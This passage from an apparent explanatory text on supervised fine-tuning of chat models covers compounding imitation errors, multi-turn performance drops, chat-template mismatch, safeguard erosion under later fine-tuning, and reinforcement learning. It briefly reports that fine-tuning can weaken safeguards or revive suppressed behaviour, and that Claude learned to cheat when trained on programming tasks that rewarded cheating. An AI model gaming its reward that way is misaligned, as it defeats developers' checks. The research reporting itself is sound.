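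The formula is more useful for showing what the guarantee depends on than for calculating how much data a real model needs. If every setting of 8 billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate model, guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 would require about 18 trillion transcripts. Real fine-tuning works with far fewer, presumably because the base model needs only small changes.

The guarantee applies only to the model's average score across requests and the replies it might give to each one. An average of 0.8 could mean that every reply scores 0.8, or that four fifths score 1 and the rest score 0. If one request in a thousand is of a certain kind, the model could fail every request of that kind and lower its average by only 0.001. The guarantee therefore doesn't ensure a good reply in any single conversation, and it doesn't cover kinds of requests that were missing from the transcripts.

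### When the model's own replies become the context

During training, the earlier assistant turns in a conversation come from the data, whereas in use the model has written them itself. In the earlier arithmetic example, the model learns to answer "And times 3?" with "12" after a correct first answer of "4". If it has just written "5" in a real conversation, it must either multiply its mistake by three or correct it, and the transcripts may contain no example of either. The same difference exists within a reply, where each token depends on the ones the model has already written.

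Researchers studied this problem in robots and games long before chat assistants. In imitation learning, a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions, and SFT is a case of this in which each action is a token or a reply. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that mistakes can compound, because each one may lead to a situation the expert never got into. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the bound as

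$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

$J$ is the expected total cost over $T$ steps, where each step costs between 0 and 1. The error rate $\epsilon$ is how often the learner departs from the expert in situations the expert reached.

In a conversation with 20 replies and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of bad replies would be 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 if each mistake affected only the reply it occurred in. The bound allows 20² × 0.01 = 4. The table shows what has to go wrong to reach different values between these two, assuming that the expert makes no mistakes.

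| What happens | Expected number of bad replies out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Each mistake spoils one reply | 0.20 |
| The model should repeat its previous answer, and keeps repeating a wrong one until a second slip happens to correct it | 1.86 |
| Each mistake spoils all the later replies too, and is equally likely at every reply | 1.97 |
| Each mistake spoils all the later replies too, and every mistake happens in the first reply | 4.00 |

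In the last row, the average error rate is still 1%, but all of it comes from a 20% chance of a mistake in the first reply. The figure of 4 is a worst case, in which the model makes a mistake at the start and never recovers. In most conversations, the user can point out a mistake or move on to something else.

Compounding also depends on how the model learns. The 2024 result above limits the difference between whole sequences by an amount that does not grow with their length. The two results are compatible because they start from different quantities. Ross and Bagnell take the error rate per step as given and ask how much damage it could do. The later result starts from a number of complete transcripts and the logarithmic loss used in SFT, which sums the penalties over each transcript. If the model can match the source and has enough transcripts, its errors per step must be rare or harmless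 enough that long sequences stay close to the source's.

The weak point is the assumption that the model can match the source. It may fail because the model is too small, or because its developers are training it to imitate a much stronger one, which is now common in SFT. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can then grow with length. If $\epsilon^2$ is the squared distance between the source and the best available model, and $H$ is the number of tokens, there are cases where next-token training ends up with a squared distance of around

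$$\min(1,\ \epsilon^2 H)$$

With $\epsilon^2 = 0.0001$ and a reply of 1,000 tokens, this is about 0.1, ignoring constants. A good model exists in these cases, but training doesn't find it. Other methods could in theory avoid the growth, but the one in the paper requires too much computation to be practical. The researchers also prove that any method that sums a separate loss for each token has this weakness in the worst case.

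These results support the claim that a model's errors can compound if it can't represent the source of its transcripts, but need not if it can. This is narrower than the speculation by some researchers, including Yann LeCun in 2023, that compounding errors are a fundamental limit on models that generate text token by token. The results don't show how a particular chat model will do in a long conversation.

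### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People often begin with a vague request and add details later. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how much this lowers models' performance. They split each of 600 complete instructions, covering six kinds of task, into pieces. For example, a school maths problem about snowballs became five messages. The first was a question about how long it would take before Jay was ready for a snowball fight, and later ones added how many snowballs he could make per hour, how many he wanted and how fast they melted.

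A second language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the assistant gave a correct answer or the pieces ran out, so an assistant could guess wrong several times and still succeed. The researchers also tested each model with the original instruction in one message and, separately, with all the pieces listed in one message. They ran each version ten times on 15 models, for more than 200,000 conversations. The table shows the average scores for GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models.

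| Task | Original instruction | Pieces in one list | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Writing database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calling tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Describing a table in words | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School maths | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summarising documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all models, scores were 39% lower on average when the models received one piece of the instruction per turn than when they received the original instruction. The models scored about 95% as well with the list version as with the original, so splitting and rewording the instructions caused little of the decline.

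Most of the decline came from inconsistency. Laban and colleagues used the 90th percentile of the ten scores for each instruction to measure what the model could do on a good run, and this fell by 16%. The gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled, to about 50 points. Removing most of the randomness from the model's output narrowed this gap much less in conversations than with complete instructions. For GPT-4o, the gap fell from 41.0 to 31.8 points in conversations and from 17.8 to 2.8 with complete instructions.

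The assistants tended to offer a full solution before they had all the facts, guess the missing ones, and build on that first attempt. They also gave too much weight to the first and last messages. This closely resembles the worst case in the imitation bound, where an early mistake spoils everything that follows. But a second experiment suggests that conversation length isn't the main problem. The researchers split 31 instructions into anywhere from two to eight pieces and tested two models. Both became much less reliable with only two pieces, and adding more made little further difference. If small errors were simply accumulating, more turns should have done more damage.

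A more likely cause is that these conversations differ from those in the training data. If most transcripts pair a complete request with a complete answer, a model can reach a low loss by always answering immediately. In that case, a few suitable examples may help a lot, just as 30 dialogues nearly eliminated LIMA's failures in conversation. But the experiment on 15 models can't show how much of the problem comes from SFT, because all of them were released chat models and most had been trained further.

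The simulated users could have biased the results in either direction. They revealed one fact at a time, which is harsher than most people would be, but they always supplied all the facts in the end and rarely went off topic. They may also have been easier to understand than real people. Naous and colleagues compared opening messages from real users with those GPT-4o wrote when playing a user. On a measure of how much the words varied between messages, the real users scored 94% and GPT-4o scored 74%. Training a model on requests written by another model may therefore expose it to less varied language than it will meet in use.

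### How much harm the model's own replies do

The imitation bound attributes later errors to the learner's own earlier actions, and one of Laban's tests gives direct evidence for this. After giving the last piece of the task, the user restated all the pieces in one more message. That message contained everything in the list version, yet GPT-4o averaged 76.6 over four tasks, compared with 90.9 for the list alone. The difference of about 14 points must come from the earlier conversation.

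Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tried to isolate the assistant's part in this. They ran similar conversations with five models. When the instructions came in pieces, performance on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. The two newest models lost the least.

The researchers then replaced every assistant reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", kept the user messages the same, and had the model write the final reply again. If the model's earlier replies were the main cause of the decline, this should have removed most of it. Average scores rose only from 0.550 to 0.577, recovering roughly a seventh of the average loss. The gain was the same when the word was repeated to match the length of each original reply, so it didn't come from the shorter context.

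This small average combines large gains and losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores rose by 0.223 for calling tools and fell by 0.133 for writing code, perhaps because a model can use its earlier draft of a program. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall on the six tasks without its earlier replies. Normal training data also contains nothing like a conversation in which the assistant only writes "Acknowledged", which may have lowered some of the scores.

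In a further test, Li and colleagues replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. At least one replacement improved the result in 63.7% of them. This figure probably overstates how often a single reply caused the poor result, because the researchers had picked conversations with poor results and tried about six replacements in each, so some would have improved by chance on a second run. When the team repeated 60 of the replacements with the strongest effects twice more, 43 stayed in the same category all three times. How close a reply was to the end of the conversation was almost unrelated to whether replacing it helped.

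Wrong answers can therefore mislead a model later, as the theory predicts, but its earlier replies also contain work it needs, so removing all of them would not be a good solution. Most of the loss remained even without those replies, so the way the information arrived must also have mattered.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what the user wants. The high scores on the list version support the claim about ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026), which proposes that models teach themselves to do better in such conversations, likewise takes a model's own score on the list version as the ceiling. If models already have the ability, training may only have to teach them when to use it. They might learn, for instance, to ask a question or wait before committing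 to an answer.

### A changed or missing template

SFT trains the probability of a reply given everything before it, including the chat template's markers, so the mathematical guarantee applies to sequences in the training format. If software formats the same conversation differently, the model receives a sequence that may never have occurred in training, even though it means the same to a person. This is why Laguna's developers worried about a missing line break, and why OpenAI warns that gpt-oss needs its own format.

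A wrong template probably affects some behaviours more than others. Models seem to recognise who wrote a passage largely by its style, since role probes gave almost the same results when researchers removed the role markers. A model may therefore still understand a conversation without them. Starting and stopping a reply depend much more on particular tokens. If the software leaves out the assistant header, the model has to continue from the end of the user's message, where the loss mask excluded its predictions from training. It may, for example, add to the question or write the missing header itself.

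A model prompted with another model's template will often still answer, because the text looks like a dialogue, but it may end its answer with a token that the software doesn't treat as a stop signal.

Without a template, a chat model can behave much like a base model. Claude Opus 4.6 did so when given the bare request for a poem about cats, even though its training went far beyond SFT. Further training with the same template does not train a model to behave like an assistant outside it.

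Developers can broaden the training by varying the format in the examples, much as Reflection AI varied the system prompt in Beam's identity examples. They can't realistically cover every format that other people's software might produce, so most publish their template and expect others to use it exactly.

### Later fine-tuning

Many companies fine-tune a released chat model for their own tasks. The new loss measures only how well the model predicts the new replies, so nothing in it preserves what the model learned before unless the new examples happen to require it. For example, the small Qwen model that Shekkizhar and colleagues trained on collaborative conversations became much worse at school maths, although the data were harmless and even about maths.

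The same can happen to a model's safeguards. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) cites earlier studies which found that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmful data easily weakens them, and that harmless data can weaken them too. The second finding is more surprising because harmless data contains no examples of bad behaviour.

They explain that, at each position, SFT raises the score of the token that actually came next and lowers the scores of the other tokens in proportion to the probability the model gave them. Training therefore pushes down hardest on habits that the model expresses very confidently and that the new data don't contain.

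To make this precise, let $\pi^+$ be the probability that the model's reply is acceptable and $\pi^-$ the probability that it isn't. Let $a_i$ be the probability of token $i$ coming next given that the reply will be acceptable, $b_i$ the same probability given that it won't be, and $p_i$ the probability of the token in the new data. In the simplest version of the theory, where training on a token has the same effect on that token everywhere, and where the two kinds of reply use different tokens, the direction of change depends on

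$$-\pi^+\sum_i a_i^2 + \pi^-\sum_i b_i^2 + \sum_i (a_i - b_i)\,p_i$$

Huang and colleagues call the first two terms together the rebound force, and the last term the driving force. If the total is negative, acceptable replies become less common.

Suppose the model responds acceptably to a certain kind of request 90% of the time, and its unacceptable replies begin with one of ten equally likely tokens. The new data contain none of the tokens in question, so the last term is zero. If all the acceptable replies begin with the same phrase, the total is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.89. If they are spread evenly over ten openings, the total is −0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = −0.08, so the push away from acceptable behaviour is about eleven times weaker.

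Good behaviour learned from narrow training data should therefore be easier to undo. Huang and colleagues varied the diversity of the data in safety experiments and found results consistent with this. A real network is much more complicated than this example because training on one token affects others by different amounts. Their general formula allows for that, but assumes that the pattern of these influences stays roughly stable during fine-tuning.

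The theory also predicts that a model can relearn lost behaviour faster than it first learned it, and the results of experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and text sentiment matched this prediction. Fine-tuning can therefore hide a behaviour without removing everything that supported it. This should help developers who want to restore safeguards, but the theory applies equally to unwanted behaviour, which may be just as easy to bring back after training suppresses it.

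A developer who fine-tunes a chat model can't rely on tests of the original model. Testing only the new task isn't enough either, because the loss on that task can fall steadily while the model gets worse at other tasks.

### Scoring the model's own replies

Preference training and reinforcement learning address part of the gap between training and use. The difference is easiest to see in what each method tries to maximise:

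$$\text{SFT: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{transcripts}}[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)] \qquad \text{Reinforcement learning: } \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[r(x, y)]$$

In SFT, the reply $y$ comes from the transcripts, and the model learns to make it more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the reply and receives a reward $r$ for it. Preference training compares whole replies, which usually come from the model or a similar one.

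Reinforcement learning on a model's own replies can penalise mistakes that never appear in the transcripts. Suppose a model invents a source in 1% of its replies. If the transcripts contain no invented sources, SFT can make them less likely only indirectly, by making other text more likely. In reinforcement learning, about 100 of 10,000 sampled replies would include an invented source, and each could get a low reward. The model also practises continuing from its own words, so it can learn to notice and correct a mistake halfway through a reply.

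The older work on imitation learning gives a theoretical reason to expect this to help. Ross and colleagues proposed letting the learner act, asking the expert what to do in the situations it reached, and adding the answers to the training data. If no single mistake can add more than $u$ to the total cost, the bound becomes

$$J(\hat\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in the learner's own situations. With 20 replies, an error rate of 1% and $u = 2$, the extra cost is at most 0.4 instead of 4. The method worked well in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. For a chat model, the equivalent would be to have people take over conversations that the model had begun and write the next reply. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own situations too, but provides a score where this method provides a correct answer, so the theorem doesn't carry over directly.

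A few studies compare SFT with later training on the same model. Contractors usually preferred InstructGPT to its SFT baseline. In the experiments of Shekkizhar and colleagues, SFT increased genuine user follow-ups far more than reinforcement learning did, but it also reduced accuracy in maths, which reinforcement learning did not. This may be because reinforcement learning strengthens replies the model already gives, so it changes the rest of the model's behaviour less. For the same reason, it is slow to teach anything new. In Reflection AI's equation, a behaviour that never occurs after SFT does not become more frequent, however high its reward.

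These methods leave several problems unsolved. The prompts still come from a set that the developer chose. InstructGPT learned from its own replies, but it wrote only one for each stored prompt, so its training didn't cover how a reply affects later turns. A mistake that occurs once in a million replies will hardly ever be sampled during training. The reward also only approximates what people want, and optimising a flawed reward can make a model worse in other ways, as happened when Claude was trained on programming tasks that rewarded cheating.

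The results on piecemeal instructions are consistent with this. The performance of OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which both learned to reason through reinforcement learning, fell about as much as that of the other models. Laban and colleagues point to the two models' longer replies, which were 33% longer on average and left more room for wrong assumptions. The models had evidently not learned how to handle incomplete problems from being rewarded for solving complete ones. Li and colleagues cite newer work that reduces the decline, including reinforcement learning designed for such conversations. What a model learns from its own replies seems to depend on the kinds of conversation it practises in, much as what it learns from SFT depends on the transcripts.

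### What SFT trains, encourages and leaves open

SFT trains a property of the assistant directly if the loss on the transcripts goes up whenever the property is missing. It only encourages a property if having it lowers the loss but the model could reach an equally low loss some other way. It leaves open whether the assistant has a property if that property doesn't affect the loss.

| Property | Effect of SFT | Reason |
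|---|---|---|
| Answers the user instead of continuing the message | Trains it directly | Every reply in the loss comes after an assistant header. |
| Stops at the end of its reply | Trains it directly | The end-of-turn token counts towards the loss, unless a mistake in preparing the data masks it. |
| Describes itself correctly | Trains it directly if the transcripts include questions about identity, and otherwise leaves it open | Without such examples, the model may give the name of an earlier chatbot. |
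| Keeps its role | Encourages it | The replies are all in the assistant's voice, but few transcripts show a user drawing the assistant out of character, and some conversations move a model away from it along the Assistant Axis. |
| Ranks instructions by role | Encourages it if the transcripts contain conflicting instructions, and otherwise leaves it open | The model can often find the right reply from the wording or position of an instruction instead of its role. |
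| Holds good values | Leaves it open | The loss depends only on the words of the replies, and assistants with different values could write the same ones. |
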